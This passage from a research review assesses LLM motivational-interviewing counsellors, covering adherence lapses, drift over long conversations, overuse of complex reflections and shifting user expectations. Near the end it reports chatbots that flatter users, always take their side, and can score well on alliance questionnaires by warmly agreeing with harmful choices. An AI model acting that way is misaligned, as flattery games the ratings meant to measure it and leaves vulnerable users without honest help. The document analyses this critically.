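
Lapses can hide a real effect. Suppose that users rate an MI agent 0.6 standard deviations higher for empathy than a confrontational one when both stay in character. The MI agent slips into lecturing in 20% of its conversations, and the confrontational agent, which the model's training inclines towards kindness, behaves like a good MI counsellor in 30%. The difference between the groups becomes:

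0.6 × (1 − 0.20 − 0.30) = 0.3

The experimenter would need about 175 people per group, instead of about 45, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Coding the transcripts would show whether a null result was due to the users or to the chatbot, but it would not repair the comparison. Dropping the conversations in which the LLM lapsed would undo the randomisation, because an LLM may lapse mostly with users who demand advice.

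Some benchmarks suggest that lapses are rare. Jha and colleagues had ten LLMs rewrite the counsellor's side of 96 model MI conversations and found no non-adherent behaviour. They then tested the best three on 34 real sessions, which typically had more than 60 turns on each side, and competence remained good.

However, the clients' lines in that test came from the original transcripts, and before each turn the LLMs read the human counsellor's earlier replies instead of their own. The test therefore could not show whether an LLM would drift away from MI over a conversation it had conducted itself. Live users can lead a model away from MI. In Zeng and Nakano's experiment, users of the examples-only version kept asking for advice and the LLM kept giving it. A tenth of that version's sentences broke the rules of MI, although nobody had instructed it to break them.

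A researcher could detect drift by comparing adherence near the start and end of long live conversations. Bak and colleagues already divided their conversations into early, middle and final thirds for coding, but the conversations lasted only about ten minutes. Drift would matter most for people who talk to the same agent for weeks.

### Too many reflections

Scripted agents make few complex reflections, so it was reasonable to expect that more of them would improve a chatbot. LLMs make far more complex reflections than any test of that idea covered.

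In Jha's real sessions, 39% of the addiction psychiatrist's reflections were complex, compared with about 96% of the LLMs'. The psychiatrist made 1.2 reflections per question, and the LLMs made more than 2.8. The psychiatrist's typical turn was 7 words long, while the LLMs' ranged from 27 to about 46. Jha and colleagues ranked the counsellors with a formula that raised scores for complex reflections and lowered them for length, and Gemini 2.5 Pro came first in 26 of the 34 sessions.

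Clients may not have agreed. Steenstra and colleagues had an animated LLM agent counsel eight MI experts who played people with alcohol problems. The experts rated its responses highly, but one of their main criticisms was that it relied too much on complex reflections. One said, "Sometimes it doesn't need to be so complex, it can just be simple," and added that too many complex reflections can make clients feel that nobody is listening. When the same LLM wrote replies to fixed transcripts, 63% of its reflections were complex. If the rate was similar in the role-plays, the experts would presumably have objected more strongly to a rate of 96%.

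Clients may notice the problem more easily than readers do. Two psychiatrists who read Jha's model transcripts could not reliably tell the LLMs' replies from a colleague's. They were right 56% of the time, but they knew that two thirds of the transcripts came from LLMs, so they could have scored 67% by always guessing "LLM". Steenstra's experts, by contrast, had to respond to one reflection after another, as did the Aimi users who complained about its paraphrasing.

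The usual coding thresholds set a minimum for complex reflections but no maximum, so a developer who optimises for them will keep adding more. *AI-Augmented LLMs Achieve Therapist-Level Responses in Motivational Interviewing* (2025) treats the balance between simple and complex reflections as critical to alliance. If a smoker says "I had two yesterday", a simple reflection such as "Two" may be better than a guess about what those cigarettes meant.

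### Changing users and ageing models

Users have changed since the first Roby experiment. The MIBot team ran the same hybrid version of its chatbot about two weeks before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and again six months later. *The Impact of ChatGPT Exposure on User Interactions* (Zhu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) reports that the 129 later users were less satisfied than the 143 earlier ones and found the chatbot less empathetic. About half of the later group used ChatGPT regularly.

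Dividing the test statistic for empathy (U = 10,838) by the number of possible pairs (143 × 129) gives 0.59. This means a randomly chosen earlier user would have given the higher rating about 59% of the time, which corresponds to a drop of roughly 0.3 standard deviations. The drop is about half the empathy gap between MI Roby and confrontational Roby, even though the chatbot hadn't changed. The two groups were recruited separately, so something other than ChatGPT may have contributed.

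Rising user expectations don't invalidate the older experiments, since they should affect both groups in a randomised comparison, but they do make comparisons across years unreliable. A scripted chatbot that scored 3.5 for empathy in 2021 might score lower today. The newer MIBot's six-point lead over its 2022 version on the CARE questionnaire may understate the improvement, because the newer version faced more demanding users.

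The LLM results also come mostly from models that developers have since replaced. Steenstra's counsellor used GPT-4 as it stood in March 2024, Bak's used Llama 3 8B, and most of the other LLM agents used GPT-4o. Newer models may follow instructions about style more faithfully, which would make a confrontational LLM easier to build and reduce drift. Their default manner may also differ. Findings about what people dislike, such as pressure or endless paraphrasing, should last longer than findings about how often a particular model behaves that way.

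### Whether higher engagement and alliance are good in themselves

Studies in this field usually treat higher engagement and alliance as success. A sensible argument for this is that counselling cannot help people who leave, and that alliance predicts better outcomes in human therapy. Erkan Başar, a co-author of the Roby experiments who has also studied LLM-written reflections, argues in Radboud University's *How a chatbot can give (ethical) advice on how to quit smoking* that counselling requires "that you come back and keep talking to your counsellor". He considers older chatbots too repetitive to achieve that and LLMs much better at it.

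Users also describe benefits beyond entertainment. Siddals, Torous and Coxon (*It happened to be the perfect thing*, 2024) interviewed 19 people who used LLM chatbots for their mental health. Most felt understood and not judged. One had become more open with other people and more comfortable with seeing a therapist.

Başar nevertheless recommends against using general-purpose chatbots to change health behaviour, because companies design them to keep users engaged rather than to counsel them. He favours engaging chatbots that follow strategies set by experts. Scholich and colleagues cite research suggesting that distressed people, who may gain most from companion chatbots, are also at the greatest risk of attachment and overreliance. None of the experiments comparing counselling agents measured dependence, so high engagement in them could reflect either benefit or dependence.

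A more immediate problem is that an agent can earn high ratings by agreeing too readily. Siddals and colleagues interviewed one man who said of his chatbot that "it will never challenge you" and would always take his side. Another interviewee's chatbot told her that she had become cynical, and she decided it was right. Both chose to use these tools and volunteered to talk about them, so their accounts show that each thing happens but not how often.

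A chatbot can score well on the alliance questionnaire by flattering the user. Suppose our smoker says that ten cigarettes a day is a reasonable amount and the chatbot warmly agrees. The smoker could truthfully report that the two of them are working towards goals they both accept, that they respect each other and that the chatbot appreciates the smoker. A good MI counsellor would accept that the decision belongs to the smoker but would still ask why the smoker started the conversation, and might get a lower score for asking.

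Alliance and engagement are therefore useful when they help people do what they came to do, but they are poor targets on their own. Someone who stops opening a smoking app may have lost interest in it or may have quit smoking. In Roby's five-week programme, people who quit smoking had not rated their alliance higher than the others. Of the three counsellors whose ratings Zeng and Nakano compared, the one that left users feeling most motivated also broke the rules of MI most often. Choosing that counsellor could still be right, but only a measure of what users did in the following weeks could show it.
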